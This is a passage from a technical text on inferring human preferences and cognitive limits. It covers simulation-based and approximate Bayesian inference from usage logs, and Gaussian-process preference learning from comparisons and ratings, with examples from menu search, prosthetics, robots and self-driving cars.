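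Most records of people using computers are more like Alice's than like the trips from Börlange. Clicks are much easier to log than eye movements, databases often keep only the features that seemed useful at the time, and privacy rules may allow only summaries to leave a company. Sometimes people hide information on purpose, as a poker player hides her cards. Even a detailed log has gaps. *Log2Motion* (2026) points out that usage logs record what users did, but not how they moved or what constrained them.

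Limits shape behaviour as much as goals do. Someone who takes a long time to find an item in a menu may be in no hurry or may read slowly, and a program that doesn't account for reading speed will attribute the delay to a preference. Kangasrääsiö, Kaski, Antti Oulasvirta and their colleagues therefore fitted simulated users that have limits as well as goals. In their method, θ can include the reward parameters and any other number that defines the Markov decision process, such as the probability of remembering a menu.

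### What a duration can reveal

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski describe the log with a summary function σ, which turns a full path ξ, with all its states and actions, into whatever the log keeps. For Alice, σ keeps the duration. It can also be random, to allow for a noisy sensor. The likelihood of one record is then

P(record | θ) = Σ P(record | ξ) P(ξ | θ), where the sum is over all possible paths ξ.

The first factor comes from σ. The second is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action under the policy for θ, and each state that follows. As before, the likelihood of several records is the product of their individual likelihoods.

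Suppose the motorway takes Alice 14 minutes, and a lake road and a forest road take 20 minutes each. If she loves lakes, she might take the three roads with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and if she loves forests, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. In both cases, the likelihood of a 20-minute commute is 0.8. If she doesn't care about scenery and takes the motorway 90 percent of the time, that likelihood is 0.1. A 20-minute record is therefore good evidence that she likes scenery, but not of which kind. Records from a second home, where the forest road takes longer than the lake road, could distinguish the two preferences.

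The exact sum soon takes too long to compute. With four possible moves per step, there are nearly 17 million sequences of 12 moves. A Monte Carlo estimate replaces the sum with a sample. For example, the program might simulate 1,000 commutes under θ and average P(record | ξ) over them. If 300 of them take 20 minutes, the estimate is 0.3. The simulation already produces likely paths more often than unlikely ones, so the program doesn't have to calculate P(ξ | θ) and needs no formula for the transitions. If no simulated path matches a record, the estimate for that record is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski avoided this by adding one over the number of simulated paths to each estimate.

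If the log gives times in milliseconds, exact matches almost never happen. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) doesn't require them. The researcher defines a discrepancy, a number that is zero when the simulated log agrees with the real one and grows as they differ. Simulations are random, so the same θ gives a somewhat different discrepancy d each time. The approximate likelihood is

L_ε(θ) = P(d ≤ ε | θ),

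the probability that a log simulated under θ comes within a threshold ε of the real log. If the discrepancy is zero only for identical logs, then ε = 0 gives the exact likelihood. A larger ε is easier to estimate but blurs the differences between settings.

### One round with a simulated user

The simplest ABC algorithm simulates settings spread densely across the parameter space and keeps those with the lowest discrepancies. This is impractical if simulating each setting takes hours. In 2016, Gutmann and Corander published BOLFI (Bayesian optimization for likelihood-free inference), which fits a Gaussian process to the discrepancy and uses it to choose which setting to simulate next.

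In each round, the acquisition function chooses θ. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a simulated user with that θ, by trial and error, until it does the task about as well as its limits allow. The simulated user performs the task thousands of times, σ reduces the results to a log like the real one, and the program measures the discrepancy between the two logs. It then updates the surrogate as BO-IRL does, with the discrepancy in place of the loss. The kernel is ordinary. BO-IRL's ρ-projection can't be used here because it adds up rewards along a demonstration, and there isn't one.

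After the last round, the program turns the surrogate into a likelihood. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski set ε to the lowest discrepancy the Gaussian process predicts anywhere, on the grounds that this is the best the model can do. If μ(θ) and s(θ) are the predicted mean and standard deviation, the approximate likelihood is Φ((ε − μ(θ)) / s(θ)), which is 0.5 at the setting with the lowest predicted discrepancy. At a setting where the predicted discrepancy is 1 higher, the likelihood is 0.02 if s is 0.5, but 0.31 if s is 2 because the search has tried few settings nearby. So a setting can look plausible because it explains the log or because the search has hardly explored that region, and the posterior doesn't distinguish the two.

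### Recovering tastes on a grid

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski first tested the method on a version of Alice's problem. An agent starts at a random square on the edge of a board and walks to a goal in the centre, crossing several kinds of terrain. Each kind has a penalty between 0 and 1, and the log records only the starting square and the number of steps. The starting square plays the same role as Alice's second home. Walks from different squares cross different terrain, so their lengths together can distinguish the penalties.

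The search used 200 evaluations for two penalties and 600 for three. The exact method could run only on 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 boards, and Kangasrääsiö and Kaski first had to drop all walks longer than 12 steps, which removed 3 and 7 percent of the data, respectively. Over 30 repetitions, the Monte Carlo and ABC versions recovered the penalties and predicted walk lengths about as accurately as the exact method, with no statistically significant differences. All three methods did better than random guesses. On larger boards, where the exact method was too slow, the two approximations recovered the penalties reliably.

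In a typical run, the log determined the ratio between two penalties well but left their overall size uncertain. This makes sense for an agent that always plans optimally. The only other penalty for walking was 0.05 per step, and once the terrain penalties are much larger than that, doubling them all hardly changes the best route. The test favoured the method because the agent that produced the data followed the same human model that the program assumed.

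### A user with limited eyes and memory

The test on real people involved finding an item in a drop-down menu. Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, started from a simulated user that Chen and colleagues designed in 2015. The menu has eight items in two groups of related words. At each step the simulated user can look at any item, select the item it is looking at, or declare that the target isn't there. Looking at an item reveals how closely its meaning relates to the target. The simulated user receives a penalty for the time each look takes, then a large reward for ending correctly or a large penalty for ending incorrectly.

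The simulated user learns its search strategy through practice instead of following a programmed one. This approach, called computational rationality, assumes that people behave about as well as they can given their goals and limits. If each look takes longer, for example, skipping items may work better. The model needs fewer parameters because a program can compute the strategy from the limits, but this computation makes each evaluation slow. In this case, the simulated user needed 20 million practice episodes for every new θ.

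Most of the parameters describe limits, such as how long a look lasts or how well the person remembers a menu. The researchers themselves chose the rewards for right and wrong answers. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski note that the duration of a look can count as a reward parameter because it sets the time penalty for looking, but knowing it reveals little about what a person is trying to achieve.

The data came from an experiment by Bailly and colleagues with 21 participants. The fits didn't use the experiment's eye-tracking data, which left it available for checking the fitted model's eye movements against the participants' own.

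### A good average from a bad model

Chen and colleagues had set the duration of each fixation, or look, to 400 milliseconds, based on an earlier experiment. With that value, the model predicted an average task time of 1.49 seconds, but the participants averaged 0.92 seconds. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues kept everything else the same and fitted the fixation duration to the average and spread of the task times. They got 244 milliseconds, a value often seen in reading, and the model then predicted an average task time of 0.93 seconds.

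They then split the data by whether the target was in the menu. When the target was absent, the model took around four to six times as long as people did. This error had hardly affected the average because only 10 percent of tasks had an absent target.

Refitting the fixation time couldn't correct the mismatch between simulated and real search times. When the researchers changed the discrepancy to compare searches with the target present and absent separately, the best fixation time moved only to 210 milliseconds. The simulated user needed about six looks to conclude that a target was missing and about three to find one that was there, so it was bound to be slower when the target was absent. Real people were twice as fast in that case. Changing the fixation time scales both durations together, so it can't reverse their order.

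The researchers added three mechanisms in turn and refitted the model each time:

| Model | Time, target absent | Time, target present | Looks, absent | Looks, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, refitted | 1,500 ms | 770 ms | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| With a delay for selecting an item | 1,300 ms | 1,000 ms | about 6 | about 3 |
| With recall of familiar menus as well | 570 ms | 980 ms | 1.8 | 2.1 |
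| With peripheral vision as well | 640 ms | 1,000 ms | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Participants | 490 ms | 970 ms | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Adding a selection delay of about 300 milliseconds, the time to confirm the item and click on it, corrected the simulated times when the target was present but did little when it was absent. The experiment repeated its menus, so participants could sometimes recognise a menu at the first look and know at once that the target wasn't in it. Adding this kind of recall to the model, with a fitted probability of 87 percent, corrected the target-absent case but made its times too variable. Their standard deviation was 660 milliseconds instead of 300, presumably because a user who failed to recognise the menu still had to search all of it. Adding peripheral vision, which lets the user take in the items just above and below the one being looked at, made the times less variable and lowered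 the fitted recall probability to 69 percent.

The close match in the number of looks is weaker evidence than it seems. Although the fit used only task times, the researchers had consulted the eye tracking when they decided what to add to the model. They added recall after noticing that some participants gave up after a single look, and peripheral vision because the original model predicted too many looks.

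In each case, the discrepancy was proportional to the squared error in the mean plus the absolute error in the standard deviation, both in milliseconds. An error of 100 milliseconds in the mean counted a hundred times as much as the same error in the standard deviation. The recall model's excess spread of 360 milliseconds counted no more than an error of 19 milliseconds in the mean. The researchers intended to prioritize the mean, but someone who cared about how often users get stuck would choose a different discrepancy and might infer a different user.

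By this formula, the final model fitted worse than the one before it, since its mean time with the target absent was off by 150 milliseconds instead of 80. That shouldn't happen in a complete search, because setting peripheral vision to zero makes the final model the same as the previous one. Either the 600 evaluations missed the best setting or noise in the simulations hid it. The evidence for peripheral vision comes from the spread of the times and the number of looks.

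### Different explanations for the same times

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski later fitted a similar model to the same data with 1,000 evaluations. It predicted times of 430 milliseconds when the target was absent and 980 when it was present, compared with 470 and 970 in their version of the data. It predicted eye movements much less accurately, with 1.4 jumps between items when the target was absent and 3.1 when it was present, whereas people made 1.9 and 2.2.

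This can happen because different parameter values can produce similar total times. In the 2017 model, finding a target took about 2.2 looks of 280 milliseconds each and a selection delay of 290 milliseconds, for a total of 906. In the later fit, it took 3.1 looks of 260 milliseconds each and a delay of only 50, for a total of 856. Adding the movements between items brings both to about a second. A log of total times therefore barely distinguishes the two, but a designer would draw different conclusions from each about whether to make items easier to read or easier to click.

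Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019) had the same problem when they compared fitting methods in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*. They fitted three parameters to data from ten of the participants and tested the predictions on nine others. Each method had around 700 hours of processor time.

| Method | Fixation | Selection delay | Recall |
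|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 260 ms | 150 ms | 61% |
| Nelder–Mead | 220 ms | 290 ms | 51% |
| Bayesian optimization | 150 ms | 430 ms | 22% |
| Bayesian optimization with ABC | 220 ms | 290 ms | 58% |

Nelder–Mead, a local search that moves a few points downhill, improved fastest. Later its error on the other nine people began to rise, because it treated simulations that scored well by chance as real improvements. Bayesian optimization was less prone to this because its Gaussian process allows for such noise. None of the methods had properly converged.

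Judged by the times alone, the best setting Bayesian optimization found was a user with a poor memory and very short fixations of 150 milliseconds. That fixation time is hard to believe, since earlier research puts the average between 225 and 400 milliseconds. The ABC version used the same search but multiplied the likelihood by a prior centred on 300 milliseconds for a fixation and roughly 69 percent for recall. This made the estimates more believable but the fit slightly worse. The resulting fixation estimate of 220 milliseconds is therefore partly a finding from other experiments. An implausible best fit may also mean that the model lacks a mechanism and that the fitted fixation time is compensating for it.

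In *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*, Aushev, Putkonen and colleagues (2023) argue that this ambiguity arises partly because the same person can use different strategies for one task. Their algorithm, BOSMOS, uses Bayesian optimization to choose experiments for which competing models predict different responses. It also penalises models for complexity, which the menu comparison did only informally. In most of their tests, all with simulated participants, BOSMOS cut the time needed from an hour to less than a minute. They acknowledge that no such method can guarantee the right answer if all the candidate models are badly wrong.

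### Fitting one person at a time

To adapt to an individual user, an interface needs that user's parameters. For the 2017 study, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues picked five participants, some close to the average and some far from it, and fitted the parameters for recall and peripheral vision to each one. They kept the other parameters at the group's values.

| Participant | Distance from the average task time | Recall | Peripheral vision |
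|---|---|---|---|
| S19 | closest | 76% | 91% |
| S18 | third closest | 70% | 96% |
| S23 | fifth furthest | 73% | 92% |
| S5 | third furthest | 61% | 89% |
| S8 | furthest | 54% | 87% |
| Whole group | – | 69% | 93% |

For most of the five, the individual model reduced the error on at least three of four measures. These were the time and the number of looks, each with the target present and with it absent. The model had been fitted to the two times, so only the numbers of looks are a separate check. The priors were centred on the group's values, which also kept the estimates close to those values.

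The model fit S8 poorly. This participant was the furthest from the average, and looked more often when the target was absent (3.1 times) than when it was present (2.7). The researchers suggest that S8 may have been unusually careful before declaring a target missing. If so, the cause could be a goal rather than a limit, because how much a person minds a wrong answer is part of the reward function. The researchers had fixed that part for everyone, and the program could adjust only recall and peripheral vision, so it could represent S8 as forgetful but not as careful. It also could not represent a user who plans around the system, for example by answering slowly to influence how the menu adapts.

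The 2019 study fitted the model to each of seven individuals. Three had posteriors very close to the group's, and two stood out. One of these had a very long selection delay and very short fixations, and the other had a posterior with a long tail. Such cases may be due to an unusual strategy, a fault in the data or something the model can't reproduce.

### Training the inference in advance

Each fit in 2017 took 22 hours on 60 processor cores, and the program had to start again for every new person. Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, did this computation in advance. They drew many settings of θ from the prior, simulated a log for each, and trained a neural network to take a log and return a posterior over θ. The program then only has to run the network once for each new person.

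They tried this on the menu data, which allows a direct comparison of costs:

| | New search for each fit | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | none | 1.5 hours of simulation, 10 hours of training |
| Fitting the group | 37 hours on 100 cores | about 10 ms |
| Fitting one person | 22 hours on 60 cores | about 10 ms |
| Settings of θ simulated | 600 for the group, 200 per person | 262,000, once |

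The network's group-level predictions were about as good as those from ABC. Fitting 18 people separately took a fifth of a second and improved the predictions on most measures. In a second task, touchscreen typing, Moon and colleagues fitted 1,057 people in 20 seconds.

The network accounts for only part of the speed. Training a simulated user takes roughly two hours, so training a separate one for each of 262,000 settings would take a single computer about 60 years. Moon and colleagues instead first trained one simulated user that receives θ as an input and adjusts its strategy to match. In their earlier work, that step alone cut an ABC fit from days to an hour or two. Without a shared simulated user, Bayesian optimization remains the practical choice because it needs hundreds of settings instead of hundreds of thousands.

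Fast inference also made it easy to check which parameters can be inferred from the times. Moon and colleagues simulated 100 users with known limits and compared the network's estimates with the true values. The estimates accounted for 74 to 87 percent of the variation in fixation time, selection delay and recall, but only 33 percent for peripheral vision. The 2017 study's figure of 93 percent for peripheral vision, which the 2019 study took as given, therefore rests on data that contain little information about it.

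A pretrained network depends on the prior from which its training users were drawn, whereas after a search the researcher can multiply the likelihood by a different prior without searching again. In the typing task, the test users came from a narrow prior based on the literature. A network trained on a flat prior accounted for only 10 percent of the variation in one parameter, the balance between speed and accuracy, while a network trained on the narrow prior accounted for 71 percent.

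Pretrained inference has since become common for models of cognition. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, illustrates why the network should return a whole distribution. If we know only that a thrown ball landed 13 metres away, the angle may have been low or high but not in between, so a single average would be wrong in both cases. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) still treats random sampling from the exact posterior as the standard for checking a network's accuracy. That sampling needs a likelihood that a program can evaluate, which the menu model lacks, so researchers have to rely on simulated users with known parameters.

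Revising the model also takes more computation. Each mechanism that Kangasrääsiö and colleagues added would have required new simulations and a new network. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) address this with CogFormerV2, a single network that covers a space of models, so a researcher can change the model and refit it without starting again. An earlier version, described in *CogFormer* (2026), made use of the speed of most cognitive models, which run in milliseconds. This approach is harder to apply to a simulated user that has to learn its strategy first.

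Some recent methods keep the simulated user but need more than a coarse log. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that updates its estimate of a person's memory limits after each observed action, so that it can help during the task. The tests so far use simulated people in a small maze. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), a network learns to imitate the ideal decision-maker for any setting of costs and perceptual noise. Ordinary Bayesian inference can then estimate the costs and noise from a person's movements, so θ again includes part of the person's goals.

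*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a network to map behaviour directly to a reward function, without explicitly modelling the person's limits. The network learns people's typical errors from examples, each of which must pair someone's behaviour with a known reward function. A log of menu clicks doesn't include these reward functions, and the simplest way to get them is to ask people what they prefer.

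## Modelling the person's utility from comparisons and ratings

Asking also works for people who can't demonstrate what they want. Someone with a powered prosthetic leg can't show the leg how its knee should move. An engineer could write a reward function for her, but Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017) point out in *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies* that this is hard. Measuring her energy use and the symmetry of her gait takes equipment and expertise, her comfort and sense of stability are hard to measure at all, and someone would still have to decide how much each matters to her. But she can easily walk for a few seconds with each of two settings and say which felt better.

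This approach therefore puts the Gaussian process on the person's latent utility f(x), where x is an option such as a setting of the leg or a route to work. The program gets only answers such as "the first one", so it needs a likelihood that connects them to f.

### From a utility to an answer

Most of this work uses the likelihood that Chu and Ghahramani (2005) introduced to Gaussian processes in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. This likelihood builds on a model of human judgement that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

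Suppose the program offers the commuter two routes, a and b. When she compares them, she misjudges each one slightly, so that they seem to be worth f(a) + ε₁ and f(b) + ε₂. The two errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. She picks a if it seems better, which happens when

ε₂ − ε₁ < f(a) − f(b).

The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs, 2σ². Its standard deviation is therefore √2σ, and the probability that she picks a is

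P(a ≻ b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2σ)).

This is the probit likelihood. Its probabilities are very similar to those of the softmax rule, which assumes Gumbel errors instead.

If a is better by 1 and σ = 1, she picks it with probability Φ(0.71), or 76 percent, so about one answer in four is wrong. Suppose the program considers only two hypotheses, that a is better by 1 or that b is better by 1, and starts with 50 percent on each. If she picks a, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 76 percent. If she picks a again, the likelihoods are 0.76² = 0.578 and 0.24² = 0.058, and the probability rises to 0.578 / 0.636, or 91 percent. A third answer for a would raise it to 97 percent, while an answer for b would bring it back to 76 percent. The calculation assumes she judges the routes afresh each time. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the second answer adds no evidence.

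The probabilities depend only on differences in utility relative to σ. They stay the same if 5 is added to every utility, or if every utility and σ are doubled. Programs therefore fix the scale in advance, so a gap of 1 for one person can't be compared with a gap of 1 for another.

### Why the posterior needs an approximation

If the commuter reported her utilities with normal errors, the usual Gaussian process formulas would give the exact posterior. When she instead chooses between options, the posterior is proportional to the Gaussian process prior multiplied by one factor of Φ for each answer, and this product is not normal. Choosing a over b makes negative values of f(a) − f(b) much less likely but hardly affects large positive ones, so the distribution becomes skewed. The integrals needed for predictions generally have no closed form.

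Chu and Ghahramani's method uses Laplace's approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution. The program first finds the utilities with the highest posterior probability. This search is fairly easy because the posterior has only one peak. The program then measures the curvature of the posterior's logarithm at the peak, and uses the normal distribution whose logarithm has the same peak and curvature.

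The error from Laplace's approximation can be small. Suppose two routes, a and b, are so different that the kernel treats their utilities as unrelated. Each utility has prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ = 1. After the person chooses a over b once, the exact posterior for the gap f(a) − f(b) has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 1.17. Laplace's approximation gives 0.72 and 1.15. It places its mean at the peak of the exact posterior, which is slightly below the true mean because the posterior has a longer tail on the right.

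For a route x that the commuter has never compared, the predicted utility is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f̂, where f̂ lists the utilities at the peak of the posterior. This is the ordinary Gaussian process formula with prior mean zero and estimated utilities in place of observed ones. One answer therefore raises the estimates for routes similar to the one she chose and lowers them for routes similar to the one she rejected. Unlike in an ordinary Gaussian process, the variance depends on her answers as well as on the questions. An answer that the model had confidently predicted adds almost no curvature at the peak, so it removes almost no uncertainty.

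To predict her next choice, the program adds the variance of the gap, which represents its uncertainty, to the variance of her errors. In the example, these are 1.15² and 2, so she should pick a again with probability Φ(0.72 / √3.32), or 65 percent, compared with an exact figure of 67 percent.

### From a fixed set of answers to a search

Chu and Ghahramani's model learns from whatever comparisons it receives. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) let the program choose the comparisons, using expected improvement, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*. They built it into a tool for digital artists, who may recognise the right look for a material without knowing which rendering parameters produce it. They argued that modelling an artist's whole utility accurately would waste questions on materials the artist will never use. Brochu applied the idea to animation in 2010. In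 2017 González and colleagues treated the search as a series of duels between options and called this preferential Bayesian optimization.

In each round, the program uses the acquisition function to select two options, the person tries both and picks one, and the program adds the answer to its data and recomputes the approximate posterior. The choice of pair depends on whether the goal is to find only the best option or to learn the whole utility function.

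### Trying it on people

Thatte and colleagues tuned the strengths of three simulated knee muscles in the controller of a powered leg. Their seven participants were healthy people who wore the leg on a modified knee brace. After an hour's practice on an earlier day, each participant made 50 comparisons for each of three methods of choosing pairs of settings, walking on a treadmill for ten seconds with each setting. They then tried each method's best setting and rated it from 1 to 5, repeating this in all six possible orders.

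Participants gave a mean rating of 4.0 to the settings found by the new rule, which picks the pair expected to reveal most about where the best setting lies. They gave 3.5 to the settings found with randomly spread pairs and 3.1 to those found with expected improvement. Expected improvement did worst probably because it ignores the errors in people's answers and often asks them to compare settings that feel almost the same. Participants didn't rate an untuned leg or one tuned by an expert, so we can't tell from these ratings how much the comparisons improved the leg.

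Several studies of robots use the same kinds of questions but a simpler model of utility. In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots*, Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) had 25 people shake the front paw of a dog-like robot. Each person chose the handshake they preferred from each of ten random pairs, which differed in amplitude, frequency and stiffness. The program then demonstrated the handshake it predicted the person would like best. Nineteen people were happy with it, five were neutral and one was displeased.

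The handshake study modelled utility as a weighted sum of the three features. Under such a model, more amplitude is either always better or always worse, so the model can't represent someone who likes a medium shake best. A Gaussian process can, though it usually needs more answers because its assumptions about utility are weaker.

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) also used a weighted sum, with features that a neural network extracted from the robot's movements. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, 14 participants taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small social robot to look happy, sad and angry. Participants ranked three movements at a time, for five minutes per task. The algorithm combined an evolution strategy, which moves the search towards movements the person ranked highly, with a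 rule that keeps the three movements easy to tell apart.

Participants rated the combination 5.50 for ease of use on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 5.13 for the rule alone and 4.87 for the evolution strategy alone. The combination also gave them the strongest sense that the robot was changing because of them. These ratings measure how the teaching felt, and the study didn't test whether the learned rewards predicted participants' later choices. These feelings can still matter because people who see no progress may stop answering before the model has learned much.

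### Ratings instead of comparisons

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, and usually less. In the example with 76 percent reliable answers, one answer gives about 0.2 bits about which route is better. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) argued for numerical ratings on these grounds. They cited George Miller's review of experiments on perception, which found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies in one respect, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. Ratings can also show that one option is far better than another.

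The probit model supports part of this argument. It treats a comparison as the sign of the difference between two noisy private ratings, so if people could report those ratings, the program would learn at least as much from them as from the comparison. But the ratings people report may have larger errors. Daniel and colleagues accepted that people judge better in relative than in absolute terms and that their ratings of robots are noisy, so they estimated the size of the noise from the data. If the noise is normal, a Gaussian process can use ratings directly, without Laplace's approximation.

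They tested this on a robot hand that had to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. The controller had 15 parameters, one for each joint, but the reward model used only the forces at the fingertips. A reinforcement learning algorithm improved the grasp over 150 attempts, using predicted ratings for most of them. A person rated an attempt, on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000, only when the program's uncertainty about it was large compared with the noise in the ratings.

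The robot learned a firm grasp that kept the box upright in all three trials, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the third trial, a thumb joint broke after about 80 attempts and the old grasp stopped working. The program then requested more ratings as the robot tried new kinds of grasp. With a simple hand-written reward based on the same forces, the robot also learned to lift the box, but not to keep its orientation.

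In a 2015 follow-up, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues taught a real robot to swing a pendulum upright with about eight ratings on average. They report giving the ratings in the robot experiments themselves. Researchers who know what the program measures probably rate more consistently than strangers would. Neither study ran the same task with comparisons, so the case for ratings over comparisons depends on Miller's figures, which measure how well people tell stimuli apart, not how well they know what they want.

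One compromise is to ask which of two options is better and by how much. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) reports that this method learned faster than plain comparisons under ideal conditions and seemed robust to inconsistent answers.

### Allowing "no difference"

If two routes seem equally good to the commuter, a program that insists on a choice will record a coin flip as a preference. Statisticians have had models with a third answer since at least 1970. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) added one to the probit model and used it to choose questions as well as to interpret answers. The person says "no difference" when the gap she perceives is smaller than a threshold γ, which the program learns. The probabilities become

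P(a better) = Φ((f(a) − f(b) − γ) / (√2σ))

P(b better) = Φ((f(b) − f(a) − γ) / (√2σ))

and the rest goes to "no difference". With a true gap of 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, she prefers the better route 64 percent of the time, the worse one 14 percent, and neither 22 percent. With no true gap, the last figure rises only to 28 percent, so a single "no difference" is weak evidence that two options are equal. It becomes much stronger when her errors are small compared with γ.

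Erarslan and colleagues tested the model on seven standard test functions, with simulated people who had no clear preference in 10 to 34 percent of random pairs. After 30 rounds, it recommended better options on average than the same method with γ fixed at zero, and better than two existing methods in the cases where those could run. On one smooth function, it also ranked 90 percent of random pairs correctly, compared with 82 percent when γ was zero. The simulated people answered exactly as the model assumes, which helps the method. When they always had a definite preference, an existing method found better options than this one.

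Three people who operate a food extruder then used the method to develop a plant-based meat substitute. They adjusted the temperature, water feed and screw speed, and compared each sample with the previous one while it was still warm. Each sample took five to ten minutes to make. Over 30 rounds, each operator answered "no difference" two to four times. All three were satisfied with the final recommendation, and none preferred any of the one to four alternatives they then tried on their own. There was no control condition, and the operators answered "no difference" too rarely to tell whether offering that option improved the result.

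### Several utilities in one person

A single utility function puts all options in one order. If the commuter prefers route a to b for its scenery, b to c for its few turns, and c to a for its speed, no utility function can agree with all three answers, and the probit model has to treat at least one of them as an error. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) drops the assumption that a utility ranks every option, so its model can represent such cycles. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents a single framework that covers both conflicting utilities and limits on what people can tell apart.

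In *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026) give the person several complete utilities, which they call archetypes, and assume that each answer comes from one of them. If archetype k produces a share ηₖ of the answers, then

P(a ≻ b) = Σ ηₖ Φ((fₖ(a) − fₖ(b)) / (√2σ)), where the sum is over the archetypes.

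Suppose the commuter is relaxed on 60 percent of mornings, when the lake road is better for her by 1, and late on the other 40 percent, when the motorway is better by 1. With σ = 1, she picks the lake road 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 55 percent of the time. A model with one utility would fit this with a gap of only 0.18, which wrongly implies that she hardly cares which road she takes, although she cares every morning. If her mood varies at random, both explanations fit her answers about this pair equally well. To tell them apart, the program needs answers about other pairs, or moods that last for several questions.

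Dubey and colleagues tested the method on two artificial problems and on the design of a plastics plant, with 10,000 simulated designs and seven objectives. Each archetype weighted the objectives differently. In one comparison, the gap between the best design found and the best possible one was 0.282, compared with 0.697 for a method that assumes a single utility. When the simulated person had only one utility, a single-utility method performed better.

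All the people in these tests were simulated. In the plant problem, the three archetypes stood for stakeholders with economic, environmental and health priorities. The method looks for the one design with the highest average utility across archetypes, which makes sense for a plant because it is built only once. A navigation program can suggest a different route each morning, so it would need to infer which archetype is active, not just how common each one is. The method uses Gaussian processes to model the seven objectives, while the utilities have a fixed form with unknown weights.

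### When answers and actions disagree

People may not do what they say they prefer, or may later regret doing it. The commuter might choose the lake road in every comparison the program shows, but take the motorway every day. A knee setting that feels good for ten seconds on a treadmill may be tiring after an hour, and people also get used to a device as they wear it. Thatte and colleagues suggested adding time as an input to the Gaussian process to allow for such changes.

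The likelihood cannot represent such a mismatch because it treats errors as random. Random errors average out over many answers, but a consistent bias doesn't. If people tend to favour whatever they tried last, for instance, more answers will only make the program more confident in the wrong utility. Erarslan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out effects of presentation order. In their procedure each new sample comes second, so a bias towards the most recent sample would make later samples look better than earlier ones.

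Some of the human studies include a partial check. The prosthesis users rated the final settings in every order, the extruder operators looked for something better, and most of the people who shook the robot's paw were happy with the result. But people made these judgements at the end of each experiment, so we don't know whether they would still endorse the result after a month of use.

One argument for asking people is that demonstrations contain errors too. A person may lack the skill to do what she wants, and Daniel and colleagues note that demonstrating with a robot requires skill at handling the robot as well as at the task. They compared ratings with demonstrations in simulation, on tasks where an arm's path had to pass through one or two given points. The demonstrations came close to the points but missed them slightly. The table gives the reward of the best policy found after a given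 number of ratings or demonstrations.

| Task | Source | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | Ratings | 995 | 999 | 999 |
| One point | Demonstrations | 983 | 977 | 984 |
| Two points | Ratings | 971 | 998 | 999 |
| Two points | Demonstrations | 994 | 996 | 996 |

On the two-point task, five demonstrations helped more than five ratings, presumably because a demonstration shows a whole path. Extra demonstrations hardly helped, since they were all slightly inaccurate, while extra ratings kept improving the result. However, the simulated ratings were the true reward with only random noise added. The test therefore shows how imperfect demonstrations limit the result, but it doesn't cover the kind of biased answer that the objection is about.

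A program can also use both sources and treat one as more reliable than the other. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) does this for self-driving cars. Five weights determine how strongly the car avoids hard acceleration, braking, cornering and jerky movement. The passenger compares two laps of a 2.4-kilometre track, driven with different weights. Before asking the passenger anything, the program uses recordings of human drivers to build a virtual passenger that prefers laps similar to the recorded driving, and adds 243 of the virtual passenger's comparisons to the data.

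These comparisons get a much larger σ than the real passenger's. If it were ten times as large, an answer about a gap of 1 would raise a 50 percent prior to only 53 percent, compared with 76 percent for the real passenger. A few of her answers can therefore outweigh the recordings where she disagrees with them.

In one run, the informed version's first pair of driving styles included one as good as the best that ordinary preferential Bayesian optimization found in about 60 rounds, which would take 288 kilometres of test laps in a real car. The informed version was consistently better over five runs of each, and it mostly avoided extreme speeds and uncomfortable cornering while searching.

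In this study, Theiner and colleagues used a simulation in place of a real passenger, built in the same way from a driving style they had held back. The simulated passenger preferred laps that resembled that style. This design assumes that people want to be driven the way people drive. A passenger who drives fast but likes a gentle ride would be a harder test, because her own laps would be misleading evidence of what she prefers.

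## Finding the best option or learning the whole reward

A self-driving car needs only one driving style that its passenger likes, so its program has little reason to learn which of two uncomfortable styles she dislikes more. But the commuter's favourite kind of route may not exist in a new town, and her navigation program then has to rank the available routes. People answer only a limited number of questions, so a program that asks mostly about likely favourites learns less about the other options.

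### What five questions leave unknown

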